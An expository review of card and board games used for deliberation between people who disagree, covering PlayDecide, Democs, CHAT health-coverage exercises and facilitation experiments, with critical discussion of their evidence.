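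Speaking from a card also gives people some distance. *Decide Evaluation Report* (Duensing and Lorenzet, 2007) quotes a player in Newcastle who felt less exposed when taking a position based on the cards. *Changing standpoint on issues, by playing* (Duensing, 2010) makes a similar point about story cards, which let players begin with other people's experiences instead of their own.

The group spends another 30 minutes on discussion. Players can talk freely or in rounds, which guarantee quiet people a chance to speak. A player who uses a card to support a point puts it in the middle of the table, where the group clusters the cards by sub-topic. Anyone can write a white card to add a fact, argument or opinion that the deck lacks. If the discussion stalls, the facilitator hands out a challenge card. In one example from the Open University's *How DEMOCS works*, the player has to imagine what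 their grandparents would say about the topic.

In the last 20 minutes, the group names each cluster and writes down three to five main points, which can include that opinions differ. Everyone reads four policy positions and votes individually on each. After everyone has voted, the group looks for a position that all can agree on. If there is none, they can write a fifth and vote on that too.

The individual vote records disagreement before the group tries to settle it. However, Duensing and Lorenzet found that groups usually passed around a single voting sheet, which lets later voters see earlier votes. Separate slips would prevent this. Players have also been talking for about an hour by the time they vote. Science in School's *Democs* describes a school pack in which students also vote at the start, so they can see how their views change.

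### What happened when people played

Decide, the project that created PlayDecide, held 64 events in 12 European countries between January and July 2006, with 1,200 to 1,500 people in total. Duensing and Lorenzet studied nine events closely. Their main quantitative measure was a word-association exercise. Players received a sheet naming the topic, such as "nanotechnology", and wrote down words they associated with it. After the game they added more words in a different colour.

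On 157 sheets, players wrote 125 ethical terms before the game and 307 after it. All of the increase came from two topics, nanotechnology and brain enhancement. On the other three topics, which had a total of only 21 sheets, the count went from 52 to 51. Players had just spent an hour and a half with cards about ethical issues, so they probably picked up some of the vocabulary. They seem to have noticed more issues, but the sheets don't measure whether opponents moved closer together.

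In one session of the game at a homeless shelter in Vienna, seven homeless people and four staff members spent about two hours discussing responsibility for passing on HIV. The facilitator left out the most complicated cards, and some players read in pairs. The story cards led people to talk about their own lives. One man said he had caught hepatitis C from a shared needle and had feared that he had HIV as well. The players generally agreed that people who know they have HIV should be legally responsible for telling their sexual partners. But two of the positions they voted on were hard to tell apart, so the vote had no clear result and did not reflect this agreement.

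In some groups, the ballot may have recorded more agreement than there was. One Italian player said his group had cut out the extreme positions and chosen "an average". In other groups, one or two people, especially those with a scientific background, persuaded the rest. An engineer was happy with his group's decision because it reflected his own idea. On a voting sheet, these outcomes look the same as an answer the whole group worked out together.

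Players report favourably on Democs. Walker gives questionnaire results from about 60 games with nearly 350 players. Half came to better understand views different from their own, and a quarter became more sympathetic to them. Seventy per cent felt slightly clearer about the rights and wrongs of the issue, and 12 per cent felt much clearer. A large majority identified dilemmas in their own thinking, but only just over a quarter resolved them. *Democs* (Gakhal, Parry and Onyiliogwu, 2013) describes a later programme in which 93 per cent agreed that they had felt safe to say what they felt and thought. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary conversation of the same length might have done as well.

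### Rules that get in the way

Some players struggle with the game. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports concerns that the process is complex and can divert people from the issue. Walker admits that Democs had too many bits of paper and that the foundation had not yet made a kit that anyone could open and play straight away. At the Decide events, discussion often began only after five to 15 minutes of silent reading, and some players worried that they were doing it wrong.

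According to Participedia, a British project brought Democs to 30 schools and 1,189 participants, and 74 per cent of the young people said they had enjoyed it. But the results depended heavily on the time available, and teachers found it difficult to let pupils run their own discussion. Duensing, who helped evaluate the project, recalls a nanotechnology session that generated only "academic sleepiness". She also thinks a meaningful dialogue needs at least two hours, which is longer than a class period.

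The yellow card seems to work in some groups and not in others. Players in the Vienna shelter used it often and with a lot of humour, for instance when two people talked at once. But evaluators never saw British players use it, and Italians raised it as a joke. In Estonia, a ceramicist could not follow an argument between biologists but was too polite to show them her card. A facilitator therefore still has to look out for people who don't get a chance to speak.

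Visiting experts can also interrupt a game. Duensing saw a conversation stop when a scientist came to the table to listen, but did not see this happen when the scientist was one of the players.

The usual response to complaints about the rules is to relax them. Groups that dealt the information and issue cards together talked roughly as much as those that followed the printed order. *FUND Summative Evaluation Report* (Duensing and Rowe, 2011) describes a version for adult learners in Dublin, some of whom had difficulty reading. The designers halved the number of issue cards and replaced written stories with material such as a television advertisement and a radio clip. Such changes let more people take part but make results harder to compare between groups.

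### When the menu produces the agreement

Whoever writes the policy positions has a lot of influence over the result. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* (Ward, Ní Shé and colleagues, 2019) reports on a PlayDecide game about patient safety, which 101 junior doctors played in two Irish hospitals. Ninety-eight per cent voted for a position under which patient safety is the top priority and all staff report all their safety concerns without fear of recrimination. The position at the other extreme was that staff are too busy to report concerns, and that reporting is a waste of time if a patient wasn't harmed or at risk. Ward and colleagues take the vote as a clear sign that junior doctors want reporting to be a priority, but it is hard to imagine many doctors voting against the first position in front of their colleagues.

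In one of the hospitals, 81 per cent also supported reporting only serious concerns, which contradicts the first position. PlayDecide players can support several positions at once, whereas CHAT players share a limited budget and must give up one thing to support another. The positions that groups added were more informative. One group wanted senior staff to help filter juniors' concerns, and another changed "all concerns" to "all reasonable concerns". Interviews and game notes also revealed obstacles that did not show in the vote. Many junior doctors saw reporting as the nurses' job, and some feared it would damage their careers.

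Unusually, the study checked what people did afterwards. In one hospital, 41 questionnaires from before the game mentioned an incident, and in 9 of them the doctor said they had reported it. After the game, the figure was 14 of 29, a statistically significant rise. In the other hospital, the change from 13 of 47 to 7 of 18 could easily be due to chance. Even the rise in the first hospital is uncertain, because staff turnover means some doctors who answered afterwards may not have played. A larger share of the later answers also came from the more experienced junior doctors, who reported incidents at a higher rate both before and after the game.

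It is better to offer positions that reasonable people could reject, and to let them say how strongly they object. Walker reports the votes from six Democs games played for the Human Genetics Commission, a British advisory body. The 47 players considered how to regulate genetic testing kits sold over the counter, and not all of them voted on every position.

| Position | Not acceptable | Acceptable | Support | Abstain |
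|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary code, no limit on types of test | 29 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Voluntary code, with a doctor involved in high-impact tests | 5 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Strict regulation, similar to that for prescription drugs | 11 | 14 | 18 | 1 |

The last two positions had almost equal support, at 20 and 18, but 11 people rejected strict regulation and only 5 rejected the voluntary code with a doctor's involvement. That code is therefore a plausible answer for a group that wants something nearly everyone can accept. However, when the options run from loose to strict, people are tempted to settle near the middle, as the Italian player's group did when it chose an average.

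The fifth position, which each group words itself, is the main safeguard against poorly chosen printed positions. In the nanotechnology kit, the four printed positions ran from rapid expansion with minimum regulation to no research without specific public agreement. A Belgian contribution accepted one of them on condition that public dialogue did not slow down research. Others objected to treating nanotechnology as a single subject. A German one called for a ban on military uses, and a British one for separate policies for different sectors. These answers reveal more than a vote for "regulation" would have, but analysts cannot add them up across tables because the wording differs. An addition that keeps appearing should be included in the next set of printed positions.

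### Who writes the cards

The deck's author also sets much of the discussion's agenda. Players can dispute a biased card but may not notice a missing fact. For the GM kit, the New Economics Foundation relied on one independent expert, the ethicist Donald Bruce, whom civil servants expected both sides to respect. Walker concedes that a single perspective is not ideal and says the foundation would probably add advisers from organisations on different sides.

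Trials with ordinary players can expose gaps too. Volunteers who tried a kit on stem cell research had questions about the status of the embryo, so the designers added in vitro fertilisation to the topics. During a game, players can use white cards to raise subjects that the author left out. The Open University suggests that makers and players should both set the agenda, and argues that they do so in practice. But white cards help only players who already know what is missing. In the dispute over the emergency department, a resident who had never heard of the evidence on practised heart teams could not add it.

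### Values of Solidarity

Other games put the values on the cards. Rácz, Toutikian and Ogrodzka designed "Values of Solidarity", a game in *The Gamified Workshop Toolkit*, mainly for arts and culture teams that are just starting to work together. Four to eight people play for two to three hours with 26 value cards, each with a short definition, and 33 conflict cards.

The value cards lie face up, and each player silently chooses two without touching them. Players therefore decide before they know what the others have picked, and two people can choose the same card. Each player then takes two minutes to show their cards and share a story, a thought or a joke about them.

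Next, they take turns drawing conflict cards, and the group tries to agree on which values someone has compromised. In one conflict, the team wants to split a restaurant bill equally, although one member could afford only a salad. In another, two colleagues disagree about whether everyone on Earth is equally responsible for climate change or rich countries are more responsible. The conflicts give everyone the same example of a value to discuss, which a plain card sort does not.

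At the end, each player becomes the "guardian" of one value for the rest of the project and explains how they will protect it. The team leaves with a list of values but no order of priority. That may be enough for colleagues who want to get along, but opponents on a public issue would still need to decide what to do when two of the values conflict.

This deck, too, reflects its designers' outlook. On one conflict card, a team member suggests that the team pray together before each meeting and takes offence when the others protest. The designers list freedom, dignity and open-mindedness among the values at stake. None of the 26 cards names faith or tradition, so the person who wants to pray has no card for what they probably care about most. The designers call their list "very subjective" and invite users to write new conflicts. A group with religious members would also need to write new value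 cards.

### Cards for decisions about technology

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed the Value Cards toolkit to teach computer science students about the social impact of machine learning. The cards mostly describe computer models and the people those models affect. Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

Eight model cards each give the error rates of one version of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The false positive rate is the percentage of non-reoffenders the software wrongly predicts will reoffend, and the false negative rate is the percentage of reoffenders it wrongly predicts will not. One model has a false positive rate of only 10.1 per cent but a false negative rate of 65.2 per cent. Its false positive rate is also higher for African American defendants (15.1 per cent) than for white defendants (5.7 per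 cent). Choosing a model therefore requires deciding which kinds of error matter most, and for which people.

Each of four persona cards gives a student a role and a priority. Judges want accuracy, defendants want few false positives, community members want few false negatives, and fairness advocates want small differences between the two racial groups. Checklist cards prompt students to consider whom the software could affect and how seriously.

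Shen and colleagues tried the toolkit in an online class at Carnegie Mellon University and analysed data from 56 students in 14 teams. Three teams had only the model cards, three also had the checklists, four had the personas, and four had everything. Students took a quiz, chose a model individually, and then discussed the choice and wrote a joint proposal. Teams could report that they had not agreed, as long as they explained why. Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model.

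Average quiz scores rose from 0.68 before the activity to 0.84 a week later, and the number of performance measures that students considered important rose from 2.3 to 2.8. But every team had some of the cards, so the study cannot separate the effect of the cards from the effect of the discussion or the rest of the course. The two quizzes also used different prediction tasks. The agreement between teammates is weak evidence about real opponents, because in eight of the teams the students were defending priorities that a card had assigned to them, and a student who plays a defendant loses nothing by accepting a higher false positive rate.

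*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* describes 24 cards that pair values with harms. The cards originally came with seven-point sliders for rating an AI product idea against each value. Of the 30 designers in the survey, 21 questioned these scores, and one asked how a 5 differed from a 6 on trust. The researchers replaced the sliders with a map on which designers place product ideas in relation to two values that may conflict. The toolkit's intended users rated it favourably after watching videos about it, but these ratings did not come from groups opposed to each other.

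### Decks with no published test

Many decks on sale have no published test. The designers of Values of Solidarity, which is free, report no trial results either. Descriptions of such games often promise an effect, such as the debate and reflection promised for Quantum Delta NL's *The Quantum Futures Game*, which has 40 value cards and 19 stakeholder cards. An organiser who needs opponents to understand each other should ask for evidence that a deck achieves this before buying it.

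*Hello* is a commercial game about end-of-life care. A player reads out one of 32 questions, such as which three non-medical facts their doctor should know about them. Everyone writes down an answer before anyone shares theirs, and players can pass. *Comparing two advance care planning conversation activities to motivate advance directive completion* sets out a randomised trial of *Hello* against another conversation activity in underserved communities across the United States. The trial is designed to test whether the activities lead people to complete an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for treatment in case they become unable to decide. A similar trial could test a card game for people on opposing sides of an issue, by randomly assigning some groups to play it and others to discuss the same issue for the same length of time without cards.

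## Board exercises with a limited budget

A limited budget forces people to choose, unlike a PlayDecide vote. If paying for a night clinic leaves no money for a shuttle bus, residents who call both important still have to decide which to give up.

### What a price adds

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, which is called participatory budgeting. On an approval ballot, each voter ticks up to a set number of projects, whatever they cost. On a knapsack ballot, voters can tick as many projects as they like, as long as their total cost stays within the budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) argues that this limit encourages voters to weigh costs against benefits.

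Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, compared the two ballots in 17 real elections, using people who had filled in both. In most elections, the projects people chose cost more on average when there was no budget, but in two they clearly cost less. The most expensive project on each person's ballot cost about the same with either method, so the budget mainly affected the cheaper choices. Gelauff and Goel's explanation is that after voters choose their favourites, they have only enough money left for a cheap project. In all but one of the elections, the knapsack ballot came second and was only for research, so some voters may have taken it less seriously.

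Spending can misrepresent what people value when they have too little left for their next choice. Suppose a resident has ten stickers to spend, and an ambulance crew costs six, a night clinic five and a shuttle bus four. She wants the ambulance most, then the clinic, then the bus. After buying the ambulance, she has four stickers left, one too few for the clinic, so she buys the bus. Someone who saw only her board would wrongly conclude that she prefers the bus to the clinic.

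### How CHAT works

Marion Danis of the US National Institutes of Health, Susan Goold of the University of Michigan and their colleagues designed CHAT in 1998 to involve the public in decisions about health insurance. *Choosing Healthplans All Together* (2005) reports on the first 50 sessions, with 592 residents of North Carolina. *Experience in the United States With Public Deliberation About Health Insurance Benefits* (Danis, Ginsburg and Goold, 2010) reports about 300 sessions with more than 4,200 people in nine states. Later adaptations include *CHAT SA*, for rural South Africa, and a version about nutrition programmes in northern Ghana.

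The board is a circle divided into slices, one for each type of care, such as dental treatment or prescription drugs. Rings across the slices represent levels of coverage, with basic coverage on the outside and the most generous in the middle. A higher level gives patients more services, more choice or lower bills. Each player has 50 markers, and each level requires a number of markers based on an actuary's estimate. Buying everything on the board would take 1.3 to 2 times as many markers as players have.

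A session has four rounds and usually lasts two to three hours. Players first choose a plan alone, for themselves and their families. They then work in threes on a plan for, say, a small community. In the third round, the whole group of 9 to 15 people agrees on one plan for a larger population, such as a state. Finally, everyone chooses alone again.

After each of the first two rounds, players receive random cards that describe an illness and what their plan would pay for. They read these aloud and discuss them. In Minnesota, players spun a roulette wheel to pick the type of care, and one card was about an uninsured neighbour with a broken leg. The cards show players what it would mean to go without something they left off the board.

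In the third round, players take turns nominating a benefit and explaining why they want it. If nobody objects, the facilitator puts the markers on a large board at the front of the room. If the group can't agree, it returns to the item later or votes.

### What the Swiss groups chose

Everyone in Switzerland must have basic health insurance, and the benefits are the same across the country. Citizens often vote on health policy, but they vote for or against one measure at a time and never have to say what they would give up for it. In *Swiss-CHAT*, Hurst, Schindler and colleagues (2018) recruited 175 people through a market research agency and held one session in each of 12 cities. Half of the participants were in groups that spoke German, a third French and 17 per cent Italian.

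The Swiss board had 17 categories. Players could leave 13 of them empty but had to buy at least the lowest level of the other four, which included premium subsidies for people on low incomes. Each of their 50 stickers stood for one fiftieth of the average annual cost of covering one person. The researchers did not tell players which level matched existing Swiss coverage, and they varied that level from category to category so that nobody could guess it from the layout.

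Most people accepted less than they have now in several areas:

- 94 per cent accepted that a family doctor would control more of their access to specialists.
- 80 per cent accepted a plan without invasive life-sustaining treatment for dying patients.
- 78 per cent accepted longer waits for non-urgent care.
- 66 per cent accepted stricter cost-effectiveness rules for treating chronic illness.
- 51 per cent accepted lower premium subsidies.

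In exchange, 90 per cent wanted more coverage for long-term care, 59 per cent for dental care and 57 per cent for "quality of life", meaning problems that are not badly disabling, such as an injury that affects athletic performance. These figures are all from the first round, before any discussion. Most of the limits were at least as popular in the final round, when 91 per cent accepted longer waits and 77 per cent accepted the limit on end-of-life treatment.

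The language regions had different priorities at the start. Italian speakers, of whom there were only about 30, were more likely than others to choose either no coverage or the highest level for sexual and reproductive health. They also chose the highest level more often for accidents and acute care. For end-of-life care, they were more likely to choose either nothing or the second level, while most other people chose the first. German speakers made up half the sample, and only 12 per cent of all participants left prevention out, so most German speakers must have included it, although Hurst and colleagues write that they mostly left it out. Perhaps most of the people who left it out were German speakers.

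After the session, 78 per cent judged the plan fair to ill people, 19 per cent were uncertain and 1 per cent found it unfair. Sixty-five per cent considered it appropriate as basic coverage, while 26 per cent thought it too low. Asked what they would have bought with more stickers, people most often answered "nothing" (38 mentions), ahead of dental care and access to specialists (28 each). *Solidarity and cost management* (Schindler, Danis and colleagues, 2018) also reports that 91 per cent were satisfied with their group's choice.

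Participants could judge a plan fair without accepting the reason for having limits. Before the session, 44 per cent disagreed that rising costs make it reasonable to restrict what insurance covers. After three hours of setting such restrictions, 45 per cent disagreed. But the share who saw insurance mainly as a way to pay for everyday care fell from 80 to 30 per cent, and the rest now saw it mainly as protection against catastrophic costs.

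### Choosing alone, together and alone again

The table shows some of the Swiss choices in the first private round, the group round and the last private round. Level 1 is the lowest level of coverage.

| Choice | Alone, first round | Whole group | Alone, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation: level 2 | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| Out-of-pocket costs: level 2 | 39% | 58% | 42% |
| Out-of-pocket costs: level 2 or 3 | 55% | 58% | 48% |
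| Vision: level 2 | 46% | 17% | 58% |
| Quality of life: no coverage | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Mental health: level 2 or 3 | 56% | 74% | 68% |
| Access to specialists: level 1 | 61% | 83% | 80% |
| Non-urgent and other episodic care: level 2 | 22% | 9% | 9% |

Support for more rehabilitation rose in the group round and then fell back to exactly where it had started. The share choosing level 2 help with out-of-pocket costs followed the same pattern, but the share choosing at least level 2 hardly rose, because 16 per cent of people had initially chosen level 3 and no group did. Other changes mostly lasted, such as greater support for mental health care and for limiting access to specialists.

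Percentages in the middle column need care because each of the 12 groups produced only one plan, so the 50 per cent for rehabilitation represents about six groups. Group decisions can also exaggerate a majority without anyone changing their mind. If 60 per cent of people want something, and random groups of 15 decide by simple majority, about 79 per cent of the groups will choose it. This may account for much of the apparent consensus on episodic care, where level 1 went from 60 per cent of individuals to 91 per cent in the group round. It can't account for the rehabilitation result, because with 35 per cent support only about one group in 12 would have a majority for level 2.

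Compromise is one possible explanation for the changes. Danis and her co-authors find across CHAT projects that groups choose a slightly broader range of benefits than individuals do, since they have more preferences to accommodate. The Swiss groups did this too. Among individuals, 11 per cent bought no long-term care and 33 per cent bought level 2, but every group bought some and nearly all stopped at level 1. Someone who gives way to reach a compromise may well return to their own choice afterwards. After most groups had settled for basic vision coverage, more people than before chose the higher level. A speaker in Biel had argued that basic coverage would save one point for something else, so some people choosing alone may also have picked the higher level to use up a leftover sticker.

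Social pressure could produce similar results. In the script for a US version, reproduced in *A decision exercise to engage cancer patients and families in Deliberation* (Danis, Abernethy and colleagues, 2014), the facilitator places the stickers "if no one objects", so a person who disagrees has to interrupt. It may be especially hard to object after a personal story. In Lugano, a pregnant 20-year-old intern told her group that she could never have afforded her check-ups without basic coverage. Schindler and colleagues report that participants took such stories very seriously and that the stories led to more agreement than abstract examples did. But a story can also teach people something that gives them a good reason to change their minds.

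People may also have been answering a different question in each round. In the first Swiss round, they chose a plan for their own needs; in the second, they chose for their canton; and in the third, they agreed on a plan together. A healthy person can want little rehabilitation coverage for themselves and more for the community without contradicting themselves. In the South African study *Moving towards social inclusion*, people likewise chose first for their own family and then for the whole community.

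A session in which people always chose for the same population would help separate these explanations. If support for rehabilitation still rose and fell, the change of question could not be the reason. The cancer version came close to such a session, because its instructions were to choose for advanced cancer patients in general instead of for oneself.

In an earlier Minnesota study, *Will Insured Citizens Give Up Benefit Coverage to Include the Uninsured?*, Goold, Green and colleagues (2004) analysed the choices of 282 people, nearly all insured, who played in 29 groups. Players could spend two of their 50 pegs to insure every uninsured child in the state, or four to insure adults as well. When players first chose for themselves and their families, 54 per cent spent pegs on the uninsured. When the groups chose for the community, all 29 insured the children and 22 also insured the adults.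 When individuals then chose for their families again, 66 per cent spent pegs on the uninsured.

The last figure is the most informative because the instruction was the same as in the first round. The change of question therefore can't explain why more people included the uninsured, though either persuasion or a wish to look generous could. Goold and colleagues also checked how often a person's last private choice matched their group's choice. The match was lowest for the uninsured, at 41 per cent, and highest for quality of life, at 77 per cent. Hospital care was almost as low, at 42 per cent, so generosity is not the only reason private plans differed from group plans. Even so, 89 per cent were willing to abide by their group's plan. That willingness is useful when a group has to make a decision, but it doesn't mean that the members share a ranking.

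The Swiss results most plausibly reflect several of these things happening at once. A choice that lasts into the final private round is better evidence of what a person thinks than one that appears only in the group, though it is evidence only of what they thought at the end of one afternoon or evening.

### Inferring values from spending and reasons

Stickers record choices about services, so an analyst has to infer the values behind those choices. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of doing this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using a consultation in a Dutch municipality. In it, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain each choice in writing.

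The simplest method scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies it is relevant to. Suppose someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cooperation is relevant to the first, second, third and sixth, so it scores 80. Self-determination is relevant to the first, second and fifth, so it scores 30.

Liscio and colleagues linked a value to a policy if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it. Cost-effectiveness met this threshold for all six policies, so it scores 100 for everyone who spends all their points, and no other value can score higher. Even someone who never considered cost would appear to value it most.

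Other methods use the person's own reasons to correct the links. If someone supports a policy and mentions only cooperation, the analyst can remove the link between that policy and cost-effectiveness for that person. This relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide. The corrected rankings agreed better with the judgements of human evaluators, although the evaluators were not the participants. Liscio and colleagues also propose asking the people whose points and reasons conflict most to check the software's interpretation. In their simulated test, choosing people this way worked about as well as standard methods.

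The reasons people give are also incomplete. About 500 of the Dutch participants gave none, and people may leave out whatever seems obvious to them. In a group, they may also choose reasons that will persuade the others.

The Swiss transcripts show how misleading a sticker can be. A participant in Chur defended coverage for quality of life on financial grounds, because people whose lives go badly may become unable to pay into the insurance. Another speaker there favoured long-term care but opposed some coverage for it, since disability insurance and pensions already paid for part of that care. Hurst and colleagues report that people who limited invasive treatment at the end of life saw this as better medicine rather than a sacrifice to save money.

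Schindler and colleagues sorted the arguments into categories. The largest, with 220 instances, concerned strategy for coverage, and in 98 of these participants said only that something was essential in a basic package. Financial reasons came next with 170, followed by the protection of particular groups and the importance of medical care with 91 each. Calling something "essential" doesn't show which value makes it so, but a facilitator can ask the speaker, which is a major advantage of talking around the board.

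### Details the board leaves out

The philosopher Leonard Fleck likes CHAT but thinks three hours are far too short for the problems it raises. In *Healthcare Priority-Setting*, Fleck (2018) asks what the 66 per cent who accepted stricter cost-effectiveness rules had agreed to. Some cancer drugs cost $100,000 for a year of treatment and extend a patient's life by about three months on average, or $400,000 per year of life gained. A few patients gain several years, but doctors can't tell in advance which ones. People who endorsed the general rule might refuse to apply it here. The limit on "invasive" treatment for the dying is equally unclear, because many of these drugs are given through a drip, which may not count as invasive, and the patients may have months to live, so they may not count as dying.

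Fleck argues that our sense of justice depends on such details. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer who needs $500,000 of treatment to live one more year. Our judgment might depend on whether the smoker had a genetic susceptibility, had tried several times to quit, or had been warned by a doctor about their genes ten years earlier. Two players could put the same sticker on cancer care and disagree about whether each of these details matters.

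Fleck's other objection concerns procedures that some citizens consider deeply wrong, such as assisted dying or the genetic testing and discarding of embryos. He calls this the "liberalism problem", since a society that respects different values still has to decide whether everyone should pay for such procedures. He wants citizens to deliberate for much longer and an expert body to turn the results into detailed policy.

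In *The Value of Engaging the Public in CHATing About Healthcare Priorities*, Danis, Goold and colleagues (2018) reply that much of the complexity goes into preparing the board, and that they never meant CHAT to be the only source of public input. A board can also cover a narrower subject in more depth. But if players set priorities only for leukaemia, they can object that the money should come from another part of the health budget, and the trade-off no longer seems necessary. Danis and colleagues admit that people may reject a broad principle when they face an individual patient, but point out that this is true of principles from any source. This is a reasonable defence of using CHAT to set broad priorities, though it also confirms that the results can't settle cases like the smoker's.

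Danis and colleagues' answer to the liberalism problem is less convincing. They treat it as a worry that the majority will drown out other views, and reply that the facilitator makes sure everyone is heard and that CHAT records private choices as well as group ones. But Fleck asked what a society should do when people still object after being heard, and Danis and colleagues leave that to policy-makers.

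Mongoven (2018), in *Tradeoff Negotiation*, is more enthusiastic about the game but wonders why so many Swiss choices moved towards existing coverage. Existing policy may be a good compromise, or the exercise may have inhibited people more than its designers intended. Hurst and colleagues concede that knowledge of current coverage could have influenced players even though the levels were disguised. Mongoven suggests asking people afterwards to compare their own plan with the real one. She also notes that some conflicts remained after the session. When Hurst and colleagues asked about ways to control costs, 32 per cent put limiting the choice of doctors and hospitals among the most acceptable, and 28 per cent put it among the least.

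## Running the conversation between people who disagree

CHAT players choose alone, then together, then alone again. The same order suits a conversation about values without a board, but a facilitator has to provide the structure that the markers and turns provide in the game. Otherwise the most confident people may do most of the talking, and the final answers may reflect their influence more than what each person values.

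### An order for the session

Suppose the six residents have two hours. They start by rating and ranking the cards in silence, and hand in their answers before anyone speaks. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal where residents rated photographs of streets alone, discussed them in small groups, and then recorded a group score. The group scores were not simply averages of the private ones, because people sometimes reinterpreted a criterion, noticed something new in a photograph or changed their minds. This difference was visible only because residents had also recorded private scores.

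Next, each person takes two minutes to describe an occasion when their top value mattered to them, and nobody replies until everyone has finished. As in PlayDecide, everyone speaks before the argument starts, and the others learn which instance of the value each person has in mind. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite research by Kubin and colleagues in which personal experiences bridged moral and political divides better than facts did. *Forming shared values in conservation management* describes sessions that used film to help people step back from a polarised policy debate and talk about what connects them to a place. The drawback, as in the Swiss CHAT groups, is that a moving story is hard to argue with, so it helps to hear one from each side.

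The facilitator then asks why the value matters, for example "What does security protect for you?" Asking about the value helps because people who have to defend a position tend to repeat the case for their side. If the talk returns to the hospital plan, it is better to ask how the plan would work than why someone supports it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fernbach and colleagues in which people became less extreme after explaining step by step how a policy would work, rather than listing reasons for their view.

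After that, people restate each other's views. The nurse says what the driver cares about and why, and the driver corrects her until he is satisfied, which keeps her from caricaturing his view. Nobody has to agree, and people often discover that they have been using the same word differently.

Finally, everyone sorts the cards again in private, following the same instruction as before, so that any change in their rankings can't be due to a different question. The facilitator should collect these answers before announcing any group result.

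The Open University's *Practical Requirements*, a checklist for a values workshop, recommends six or seven people per table, with a facilitator for each table and someone to note the arguments people make and the values they draw on. Another facilitator keeps time for the whole room and can take aside anyone who needs individual attention. The checklist accepts facilitators without formal training, such as community engagement officers. Fudan University's *Mechanisms & Processes of Shared Values Crystallization* says that facilitators of its WeValue method usually need 12 to 15 training workshops before they can run even a simple session. WeValue groups have to find words for values that they share in practice but have never stated, which is probably harder than discussing printed cards.

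### How talk distorts the answers

In most discussions, some people speak much more than others. In *When facilitation is not enough*, Afsahi (2025) cites work by Mendelberg and colleagues that found gaps between men and women in speaking time and influence, even with a facilitator present. If the organisers take their results from the discussion, those results will over-represent the values of talkative people.

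Interruptions can also keep a group from hearing people's reasons, because people often name a value before they explain it. Someone who is cut off may have mentioned "fairness" without saying why it matters to them.

Deference is harder to notice because it looks like agreement. *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values* (Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues, 2016) describes British workshops in which people said how much they would donate to protect sites at sea. A few participants said early on that they objected to paying. The facilitators postponed discussion of this until everyone had written down an amount, but 26 per cent then gave protest answers, saying the money should come from elsewhere, such as taxes. In an earlier online survey, the figure was 15 per cent. The objectors may have swayed others, but participants had also just heard a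 detailed presentation on the policy and had more time to think than in the survey.

Groups also tend to declare agreement too early. In one of Afsahi's groups, a student announced that everyone agreed. Another student said they didn't, and that the first was trying to reach a consensus too quickly. A quieter student might have let the claim stand, and the notes would have recorded an agreement that didn't exist. Afsahi counted 12 attempts to push for a false consensus in three groups.

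The decision rule can protect people who are reluctant to speak up. Research that Afsahi cites suggests that requiring unanimity helps a marginalised group be heard when it is outnumbered, while majority rule helps when it is the majority. If the session doesn't need a joint decision, the facilitator can remove much of the pressure by saying so at the start.

Facilitators usually keep time, call on quiet people and remind everyone of the rules. Afsahi argues that this is often not enough. A facilitator who keeps correcting the same person singles them out, and people who are used to being listened to may see the correction as undue influence. Some facilitators go further and rephrase what participants say. That can help a conversation along, but it is risky when the purpose is to record people's values, because the facilitator's wording may replace theirs.

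### Two games tested against ordinary facilitation

Afsahi designed two games in which participants do more of this work themselves. In the first, they vote for the best deliberator. The group spends 20 minutes going over rules such as listening attentively, giving reasons and waiting for one's turn, and can change them. At the end of each round, everyone writes down who did most to create a good atmosphere. The facilitator shares the votes anonymously, and the person with the most votes wins. The idea is that people who want to look good in front of others will keep the rules in mind without reminders.

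In the second game, participants speak for a partner. After an ordinary round has brought out the disagreements, the facilitator pairs people up, and they question each other about their positions and reasons. In the next round, each person presents and defends their partner's position as if it were their own. The group then returns to normal discussion.

To test the games, Afsahi recruited 40 students at a Canadian university and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. The students met in eight groups to discuss whether British Columbia should allow religious arbitration in some civil law cases. Each condition was held on a separate day in November 2015, and trained facilitators ran every group. Afsahi then coded the transcripts for positive conduct, such as giving reasons and showing respect, and negative conduct, such as interrupting and dominating.

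| | Facilitation only | Voting for the best deliberator | Speaking for a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Groups | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Positive conduct, visible minority students | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| Positive conduct, white students | 49% | 95% | 87% |
| Interruptions | 110 | 4 | 23 |
| Interruptions per student | 7.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

With facilitation alone, about half of white students' behavior counted as negative. With either game, the large gap between them and the other students disappeared. The voting game also led students to draw each other out, which Afsahi counted 57 times. In one case, a student asked a silent group member what they thought, got "I'm not too sure", and then asked about inheritance. The answer showed that the quiet student accepted religious arbitration for inheritance but not for punishment.

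These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Only seven white students were in the groups without a game, and only four were in the partner game, so one or two frequent interrupters could account for much of the gap. Students in the same group also affect each other's behaviour, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of eight groups than of 40 people. Because each condition ran on a different day, other differences between the days could have contributed. Afsahi removed identifying information before recoding the transcripts, but a reader could still recognise a round in which people were speaking for their partners.

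The group also had few opponents. Before the discussion, 30 of the 40 students thought religious arbitration should "sometimes" be allowed, five said "never" and five said "always". Afsahi expects adults with more entrenched views to be more hesitant to speak for someone else. A person who considers abortion gravely wrong may refuse to defend it even for ten minutes, and asking them to restate the other side's view is then the better option.

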